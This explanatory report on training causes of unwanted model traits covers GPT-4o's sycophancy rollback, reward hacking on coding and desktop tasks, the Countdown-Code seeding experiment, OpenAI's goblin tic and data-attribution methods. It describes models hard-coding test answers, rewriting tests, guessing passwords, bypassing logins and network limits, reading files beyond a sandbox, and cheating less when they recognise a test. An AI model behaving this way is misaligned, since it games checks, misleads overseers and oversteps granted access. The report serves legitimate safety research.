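Users began complaining at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

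That previous version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, but that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the gains GG had brought in mathematics, science and coding. GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this account some support when he wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates, and so not only HH, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". That may well be true in comparison with HH, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that GG was sycophantic too.

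### Two accounts of the same release

OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May 2025. In both this and the newspaper's account, the test results were good, users reacted favourably and some testers had doubts. The two accounts differ on what those doubts were about. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. Employees told the newspaper that a team had discussed sycophancy by name before the release.

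Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its wording is also consistent with some testers describing a problem of tone where their colleagues saw sycophancy. OpenAI wrote within days of the event but was defending its reputation, while the newspaper's sources were looking back over several months. In both accounts, people noticed something was wrong, and the company gave more weight to the positive user tests.

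The accounts largely agree about the cause. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Employees told the newspaper that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

Shapira and colleagues' mean gap helps to explain how a change in reward weights could have a sudden effect. In an invented example, the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while the new ratings score agreement 0.8 higher than corrections. If the ratings make up 30% of the combined reward, corrections still lead by 0.11. If they make up 50%, agreement leads by 0.15, and optimisation increases sycophancy instead of reducing it. A developer who tested the ratings only at the lower weight would not have seen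 this reversal.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison with a version of HH retrained without the ratings. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects", and OpenAI's quick fix on Sunday night was to change the system prompt. However, the company still went on to replace the model. It also noted that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

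### What was selected at each step

Different kinds of selection acted on sycophancy within the same few weeks.

| Step | What happened | Type of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Training HH | User ratings rewarded agreeable answers | Direct, within the run |
| Drawing up the shortlist | High scores on intelligence and safety tests decided | Hitchhiking or chance, if this step affected sycophancy |
| Choosing HH | Users liked it and returned to it more often | Probably direct, between models |
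| Withdrawing HH | Users complained about flattery | Direct, against the trait |
| Keeping GG | OpenAI wanted to retain its gains in mathematics, science and coding | Hitchhiking, between models |

The thumbs-up data is the clearest example. It was a carrier component in the sense that it was useful, since a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. But users gave higher ratings to agreeable answers, so training on those ratings selected directly for sycophancy.

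It is less certain that flattery explains the choice of HH, because the users who preferred it might have been responding to better answers in general. Other research makes it likely that the flattery helped. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each discussed their own relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer replies. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites further studies in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more or considered them less biased. A trial that records which version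 people like and return to will therefore tend to favour a sycophantic candidate, even if the candidates are otherwise equally good.

GG is a good example of hitchhiking because the newspaper gives OpenAI's reason for keeping it, which wasn't its personality. OpenAI had to choose between whole models. Going back to an older version would have meant losing the gains along with at least some of the sycophancy, and no version with only the gains was ready. Over those few days, GG was like a bacterial chromosome that does not recombine, which selection has to keep or discard as a whole.

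Hitchhiking explains why GG stayed, but not how it became sycophantic. OpenAI said in its first statement that it regularly uses user ratings to teach models how to behave, so direct selection may have produced the trait and the gains in mathematics may have preserved it. The newspaper's explanation is also incomplete, because the previous week's version is the obvious choice anyway when a company has to replace a faulty product overnight. The wish to keep the gains better explains why OpenAI did not go back further after the emergency.

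OpenAI has not described GG's recipe in enough detail to tell whether the gains and the sycophancy shared a cause or came from separate parts of the recipe. The next default model suggests they were separate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and readier to push back against delusional thinking. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores on one of OpenAI's internal tests, where lower is better: 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 model and 4 for the reasoning version. So a model can be better at mathematics and coding without being as sycophantic as GPT-4o. But GPT-5 differed from GG in many ways, so the comparison can't identify which part of GG's recipe caused the sycophancy.

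Some users disliked the improvement. They found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such pressure can bring sycophancy back through direct selection, even after a developer has removed the training component that first introduced it.

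### Measurements from 2026

In the broadest recent comparison, from October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, each from an invented user with a known background. The users' claims were wrong, disputed or impossible to verify, and an automated grader recorded how often each model failed to challenge a claim that needed it. The grader matched human judgments about 92% and 93% of the time on two sets of examples.

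Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18%, about six messages in the whole set, to 47.88%. The 14 models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, but none newer than early 2026, so the results don't describe the leading models of December 2026. Some Claude models were close to zero on the same messages, which shows that sycophancy at the level of the worst models was avoidable with the methods of the time.

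Models agreed more often with users who signalled that they were not open to disagreement (34.2% on average) than with users who seemed receptive (14.0%). When the researchers placed a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the message, as a chatbot with a memory might, the average rate rose by 7 percentage points. It rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else had little effect, and 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding questions slightly reduced agreement. A developer who tests a model only on isolated questions will therefore tend to underestimate how sycophantic it is when it has information about the user.

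Instructions can also reduce sycophancy. Lee reports a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to simply agree reduced the number of answers endorsing delusions by 73.8%. Much of the behaviour is evidently a default that the models can depart from when asked.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but showed a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, its term for responses that are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may be unrelated, but training that penalises warranted agreement along with flattery could cause both. A test that measures only sycophancy would show the improvement and miss the increase in wet blanket responses.

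## Why does reward hacking recur in new models?

Reward hacking does not depend on biased raters. It also occurs in coding environments, where a program does the grading. Such an environment gives the model a task, tools for working on it and a set of tests, and the model earns a reward if its code passes. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the digits of a number, and the tests try 12, 99 and 305. This function passes all three:

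```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return {12: 3, 99: 18, 305: 8}[n]
```

A function that gives the correct digit sum only for the numbers in the tests earns the same reward as one that adds up the digits of any number. A model with enough access might also rewrite the tests, delete the ones that fail, or find a file that contains the answers.

Developers use environments like this because they teach real skill. Most programs that pass a reasonable set of tests also work on other inputs, so training a model to pass tests more often usually leads it to write working code more often.

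Training gives the same credit to a hack that passes as to an honest solution. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Two solve it, one passes with a lookup table like the one above, and five fail. GRPO gives all three passing attempts a weight of about +1.29 and the failures about −0.77. If the task is too hard for the model and only the lookup table passes, its weight rises to about +2.65, and there is no honest solution to reinforce. Developers need harder tasks as models improve, but until a model can solve them, hacking may be the only behaviour that earns a reward.

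Training selects directly for the hack within a run. The hack then recurs in new models because developers keep the environment for its coding gains.

### Hacking rates in successive models

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and known problems. In its February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic described the model writing special cases to pass tests. Three months later, the company reported that Claude Opus 4 hard-coded answers 67% less often on average than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

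Anthropic introduced a different coding test with Claude Opus 4.6, so the later rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The new test's tasks are impossible, so a model should admit that it can't do them, and any solution it submits is a hack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, charts results from this test. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card, gives the rates as 37.5% for Mythos Preview and 45.0% for Opus 4.6. When the models were instructed not to hack, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. The instruction reduced hacking by almost half in Mythos Preview but by only a sixth in Opus 4.6.

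The April card also covers impossible tasks on a computer desktop, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. A model that hacks might write the email itself and then forward it. Anthropic changed this test after the Opus 4.6 card, so the two cards' desktop rates are not comparable either.

In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. For the card, Anthropic used a single judge model to look for cheating in the training episodes of every model since Opus 4.6. The judge flagged episodes in which a model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and assessed whether the attempt earned reward.

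The table adds an outside test from November. Only the rates within a row are comparable.

| Date | Measure | Earlier models | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Hacking on impossible coding tasks | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| April 2026 | The same, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| April 2026 | Hacking on impossible desktop tasks, with an instruction not to hack | Opus 4.6: 31.6%; Sonnet 4.6: 20.6% | Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
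| September 2026 | Training episodes in which cheating earned reward | Opus 4.6 to Fable 5: 0.12% to 0.44% | Mythos 5.1: about 0.06% |
| November 2026 | Cheating on an outside benchmark | Opus 5.5: about 30% | Fable 5.2: about 10% |

The table's figures of 37.5% for April and 0.06% for September measure different things, so they don't show that hacking fell. The April figure covers tasks where a hack was the only way to produce a result. The September figure covers training episodes, most of which had an honest solution, and counts only cheating that was rewarded. The models in the September row also trained on different mixes of environments, which Anthropic warns may explain some of the difference between them.

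How often cheating is rewarded also depends on how good the graders are. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate, but it evidently still tried to cheat far more often than it succeeded. Some of those attempts may have been harmless, since Anthropic notes that the same action can be acceptable in one task and not in another. Still, much of the fall in rewarded cheating could have come from better environments rather than a more honest model.

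The November figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which describes a couple of days' work and calls its findings tentative. The benchmark uses honeypots, which are tasks designed to offer a chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of them. In one where it did, peralice told the model in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed with the same addition (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader. Its low average cheating rate on the honeypots may therefore be partly due to recognising them as tests.

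Other companies' models also reward hack, although the latest ones may do so less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Old environments and new exploits

One explanation for why reward hacking recurs is that developers reuse flawed environments. Anthropic trains its models to operate a computer through its graphical interface, and the September card reports that early in the Mythos 5.1 run, staff noticed that some of these environments rewarded destructive actions. A few tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. The model could earn reward by guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, by creating new access keys to bypass the login.

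Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the mix. Around half either rewarded hacking or had a flaw the model could exploit. The company had tested new environments for such flaws. It says it missed these because it had tested with older, weaker models that couldn't find some of the hacks, and because it had not rechecked older environments after improving its tests. It has removed the affected environments from future runs until it can fix them.

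The first of those reasons supports another explanation, that more capable models find flaws their predecessors could not. *Reward Hacking*, a page from the same outside summary of the April card, describes two hacks in evaluations that no earlier model had shown. Asked to speed up a training program, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%.

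These two explanations overlap. A developer may reuse a flawed environment for several models before one is capable enough to exploit the flaw, and the earlier models' behaviour would not have revealed it.

Anthropic measured how often models misused passwords and other credentials. On a fixed set of environments that even the earliest models in the comparison had trained on, the judge flagged every model in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and it never flagged Mythos 5.1. Over the whole Mythos 5.1 training mix, which included newer environments, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. For this behaviour, at least, flaws in the older set explain very little. The newer environments may have given the model more opportunities to misuse credentials, for example by including more login screens.

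Greater capability can't fully explain the recurrence either, because it determines which hacks are possible but not whether a model will try them. Hacking rates mostly fell over 2026 while the models became more capable, so Anthropic was presumably fixing flaws, or training models not to exploit them, faster than new models found more.

In a minor incident outside Anthropic, a partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, but the model could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used the compiler to read files that it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. The test was not one of Anthropic's training environments, so the two models probably did not learn this by being rewarded for exploiting that particular flaw. Both may have had a more general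 tendency to use whatever was available.

### How a few examples can seed the habit

The best controlled evidence for a general tendency comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Its environment uses a number puzzle in which the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, with 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, a correct answer is 3 × 7 + 5.

The model receives two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test, and can change both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Training rewards any submission that passes the test and adds a small reward for correct formatting. The researchers separately check each answer against the original puzzle, and count it as a hack if it passed the test but is wrong. This exact check is the main advantage of the design, because in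 realistic coding tasks it is often hard or impossible to tell whether a solution is genuine.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight small models with GRPO, and only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle itself, so an environment with an obvious flaw can still teach the intended skill.

The researchers then added a common earlier step, supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, though nobody had asked it to. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Filtering by test results, which is standard practice, could not remove these hacks because they had all passed.

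Fine-tuning alone left the models' hacking rates near zero. During the reinforcement learning that followed, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to hack within about 100 steps, and both had hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Neither had learned to hack without the fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the few hacked solutions and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout. Those solutions were therefore necessary for that model to start hacking, and reinforcement learning then made the hacking frequent.

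Some models were resistant. Llama 3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama 3.2-3B stayed below 20%, though a larger dose of hacks raised the smaller model's rate. In a further experiment, the researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama 3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three mixtures, but more slowly at 5%. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the 5% mixture and roughly 45% or more with the 10% and 20% mixtures.

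Reward hacking also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, showing them up to three test cases per problem and hiding the rest. A judge model flagged solutions that copied the visible answers into the code, like the digit-sum function above. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 4% before any training to 41% at the end for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after reinforcement learning. These figures depend on the judge, whose agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

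During training on the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost exclusively by rewriting the test file, but on HumanEval the models hard-coded answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward, not just one technique. That conclusion is reasonable, though all the tasks were short coding problems and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings, so the effect is not limited to small models.

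Anthropic's September card reports two results that could mean the effects of training in flawed environments had generalised. The company built new computer-use tasks without the login flaw from training, and every production Claude model it tested tried to guess or find credentials in all of them. On another set of unfamiliar tasks, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time. However, any model might guess a password when it has a task to finish and no instruction to stop. A model that had never trained in the flawed environments would be a useful comparison.

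The card also reports that in most long coding episodes at the very start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in its reasoning when the prompt had not. The rate rose little from then on, so whatever produced this habit was mostly in place before that stage began. One possible source is text from earlier models, since Anthropic says that its training data include synthetic data that other models generated. Anthropic believes that most of the episodes in which the model mentioned a grader did not involve hacking.

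### What would separate the explanations

For computer-use tasks, there is strong evidence that flawed environments contribute to reward hacking, because Anthropic found the flaws and saw that training rewarded models for exploiting them. The evidence that a tendency in the data contributes comes from a cleaner experiment, but one with much smaller models. Three comparisons would help show how much each factor contributes.

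| Explanation | Earlier model in the same environment | New model before reinforcement learning | New model trained in repaired environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused flaws | Hacks in the same way | Rarely hacks | Rarely hacks |
| New exploits | Does not find the flaw | Rarely hacks | Rarely hacks until it finds another flaw |
| General tendency | May hack in this way or another | May already hack on unfamiliar tasks | Still hacks on unfamiliar tasks |

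The middle column is the least decisive. In Countdown-Code, models with a seeded tendency to hack rarely did so until reinforcement learning brought it out, so a low hacking rate before that stage would not rule out such a tendency. A better test would fine-tune two copies of a model, one with the suspect data and one without, and then put both through the same reinforcement learning.

The form of the hack may also help identify where it came from. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from the reward alone, always changed the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues think the fine-tuning examples had taught the larger model a particular method. If a new model used an unusual hack that also appeared in its fine-tuning data, that would point to the data as the source. The two Qwen models differ in size as well as training,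 so this experiment can't establish how reliable the clue is.

The explanations can also combine. One model learns to hack in a flawed environment, some of its solutions enter the next model's fine-tuning data, and the next model starts with the tendency even if the developer has since fixed the environment. In that case, the third comparison would show hacking on unfamiliar tasks, and someone who checked only the new model's environments would find no flaw.

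Outside researchers can make very few of these comparisons for leading models because developers rarely publish their training environments. Anthropic's cards give rates and a few examples, which is not enough to rerun an earlier model on the same tasks. Developers could run the comparisons themselves and publish the results, or release environments they no longer use. Outsiders can test finished models on new tasks, but if other models come to behave like Fable 5.2, those tasks will have to be hard to tell apart from real work.

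## How can a trait be traced to the component that carries it?

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how staff traced a harmless habit of the company's models to a single reward signal. The models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. This trait was unusually easy to count, so the case shows clearly how far an investigation can get by comparing outputs and where it needs an experiment.

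### From a word count to a reward signal

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find these increases especially alarming, since a rare word can nearly triple in use and still be rare.

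Counting mentions of goblins is not enough to identify a tic, because some conversations are about goblins. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the context needs, and recommends comparing a model's prose with other writing for similar purposes and readers. OpenAI later identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

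Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a better clue to their source. Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

That still didn't show that training was responsible. The Nerdy personality's system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, so the model might have mentioned goblins because it was following those instructions.

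With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. Keeping the task the same is important because fantasy stories contain more goblins than answers to tax questions do, and might get higher scores for other reasons.

The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, while an unbiased reward should do so in about half. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were or how large the difference in scores was, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

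The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured goblins themselves. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Regression on both properties would help to separate their effects. A more direct test, which OpenAI does not report, would be to replace "goblin" with "glitch" in a finished answer, leave everything else alone, and score it again, much as Andersson changed the widowbirds' tails without changing their health.

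### How the habit outlasted the personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt, they might triple from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. In the hint experiment, a model similarly applied what it had learned on some questions to others.

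The parallel rise is good evidence for transfer from the Nerdy training. But another component that encouraged creature metaphors everywhere would have produced a similar pattern, and only a run without the Nerdy reward could rule that out.

The habit could also spread through reused outputs. Like hacked solutions, answers that mention goblins can end up in later fine-tuning data after a model writes them during reinforcement learning. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", but it did not report how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from them.

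OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers fell because nobody was using the prompt that brought out most of them. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out data containing creature words. The training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions.

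The Nerdy reward case shows that a trait can persist after its apparent source is gone. It isn't evidence that OpenAI tolerated the trait for the sake of capability, because the reward served a product feature rather than a benchmark.

OpenAI also has not published a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such a test can trace a trait to even a small part of the reward. In its experiments, a judge model's preference for one animal over another passed to the model in training through the judge's scores. The researchers divided the reward into a part that the judges had in common and a part on which they differed, then trained again without the differing part, which made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. The preference no longer transferred in either of the two settings they tried, although training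 changed the model just as much overall.

### Datasets that teach more than their purpose

A trait of this kind can arise without a reward. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, or chunks, each built to teach a particular behaviour. Each chunk also has incidental patterns of wording and layout, which a model can learn to treat as cues for that behaviour. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. A model should sometimes contradict users, but here something about the form of the question triggered the contradiction.

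To find such behaviours, Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It only needs to send prompts to a model, so it works on commercial models. A researcher starts by describing the failure in writing, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF then draws on a long list of prompt attributes, such as "asks for a yes or no answer" or "is about physics". In each round, a language model writes roughly 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse failures. Attributes that occur in the worst cases are more likely to be selected in the next round. After up to 20 rounds, the prompts concentrate on whatever reliably triggers the failure.

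Unwarranted contradiction appeared in 9% of the final outputs from Claude Opus 4.5, 52% from Haiku 4.5 and 85% from Tülu 3. Ordinary users would not see these rates, because SURF selects prompts that produce failures. But the failures do not depend on one exact wording. When the researchers reworded each of the prompts that best elicited failures 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version, the average failure rate for most behaviours was still in the tens of per cent. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly lowered that rate for the Claude models.

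A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), works backwards from a failure to the training data. It needs access to that data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, whose training data is available. A language model describes each training prompt and each response with ten short phrases, and a program groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a bad answer, TURF selects the descriptions of that answer that best capture what went wrong. It then finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts which features their prompts share.

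Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code nobody had asked for when a request used formal vocabulary. Of the 1,000 closest matches in the training data, 831 had prompts in highly formal and elaborate language. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

This is a fairly rough correlation. TURF counts matches without adjusting for how common a feature is in the data as a whole, so it favours common features. To find out whether a pattern in the data caused the behaviour, Murray and colleagues had to change the data and train again.

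One instructive example is coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts meant to teach Tülu 3 to challenge false premises and be less sycophantic. Around 250 of the prompts ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answers correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject questions of this form even when the premise was true. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

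Murray and colleagues trained a series of models, varying the number of these false-invention questions and the number of questions about real inventions, where the training answer accepts the premise. Removing false-invention questions or adding real-invention ones made the models less likely to reject true facts. Leaving out the rest of coconot also lowered the rate, so the trait did not come from the 250 prompts alone. Coconot was meant to reduce one unwanted trait, but it introduced another by teaching the model more broadly to contradict users. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so this was linkage, and a few hundred balancing examples could have weakened it.

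An even cleaner test concerned the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often put at the end of its solutions to two-part mathematics problems. More than 100,000 training examples contained this pattern, and 93% of the two-part problems had the phrase. When Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase but kept the problems and solutions, the trained model never used it. Nothing else in the data had changed, so the deletion must have caused the difference.

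Both experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, and later stages can alter what fine-tuning has taught. In the released Tülu 3 models, preference tuning and reinforcement learning rarely removed these patterns, but strengthened some and weakened others in a way that Murray and colleagues could not predict. One mathematics dataset, which makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning mix, often solves problems with SymPy, a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. The dataset also uses far more LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, than the other mathematics sets. When the researchers added LaTeX to test problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often, made up its results and got fewer answers right. It did so even after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which should have discouraged the habit.

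### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

TURF starts from a failure that somebody has already noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to forecast changes in behaviour before training, using Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs that helped to train Olmo 3.

They began with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on Dolci's supervised data, and broke its internal activity down into features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Soubki and colleagues used. Their main method then has three steps:

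1. Group features that tend to be active together, and group preference pairs whose answers deal with similar things.
2. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often a group of features is active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.
3. Subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset. Preferred answers may be longer throughout, for example, and so activate more features of every kind.

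The covariance between preference and a feature, as in the Price equation, can be estimated from the data before tuning changes any probabilities. If it is positive, preference tuning should make that feature more common.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. Their predictions had an *R*² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes. A second method, which predicts what the dataset teaches for a particular kind of prompt, had a lower *R*² of 0.58. Many of these prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, which is often too little to shift the model noticeably. Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the higher figure.

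The 0.9 result is narrow in scope because the test prompts came from Dolci itself, and the same set of features served for both the prediction and the measurement. The experiment shows that contrasts in the data carry over into the model's answers to similar prompts. It does not show whether the method can forecast a trait that users would notice on prompts unlike the training data.

Some of the method's predictions held up in ordinary tests. It flagged pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request and the rejected one refused, and after DPO the model refused fewer harmful requests. The method also found groups of examples that nobody would think to test for, so it can show developers which evaluations they are missing. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) mentions one group made up of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Preference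 tuning made the model more willing to write such stories.

Sycophancy is harder to trace. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO on Dolci barely changed the model's results on general sycophancy tests, although the model became more willing to go along with speculative ideas about physics. When Blank and colleagues ran DPO with Dolci on the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, which is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave up correct answers under pressure more than twice as often as before. The two groups measured different behaviours as sycophancy, so anyone tracing it has to choose which behaviour to trace. They also started from differently fine-tuned models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

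Blank and colleagues also found a much simpler way to predict sycophancy in a trained model. They trained 15 models on preference pairs whose answers were written by different combinations of models. The logarithm of the ratio of the preferred writer's sycophancy rate to the rejected writer's predicted the result with an *R*² of 0.76. A developer could measure this ratio in an afternoon, before training anything. In the original Olmo 3 data, the writer of the preferred answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the writer of the rejected ones.

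### Retraining as a causal test

A method can predict a trait well and still be wrong about its cause, because what it measures may only be correlated with that cause. The most reliable way to test whether a component causes the trait is to train again with that component changed and the rest of the recipe the same.

Blank and colleagues tested whether the preference labels were what made a model give in to challenges. They took the pairs of answers written by the large and the small model and swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones. The trained model gave in to 35% of challenges with the original labels and 0.6% with the swapped ones, compared with 12% before training. The prompts, the texts and the amount of training were identical, so the direction of the preference is the only plausible cause of the difference.

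Half of the pairs in Olmo 3's preference data come from those two writers, and most of the rest come from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In further runs, training on the two-writer pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the full dataset. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the usual increase, as did supervised fine-tuning on just the preferred answers. The carrier is therefore the contrast between the two writers, together with an algorithm that learns from contrasts, rather than the texts alone.

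Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a similar experiment on a more dangerous trait. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it complied if the request included an instruction about format. One example is a request for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. Both versions refused when the word limit was removed.

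The researchers collected 150 requests on which the two versions differed. They ran both answers to each request through the earlier version, recorded its average internal activity for each answer, and subtracted one from the other. They used the average of these differences to represent the change in behaviour. They then computed the same kind of difference for every preference pair, preferred answer minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that average. The top-ranked pairs involved requests for crude or explicit material in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

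Up to this point the evidence was a correlation. Goodfire tested it by repeating DPO with altered data:

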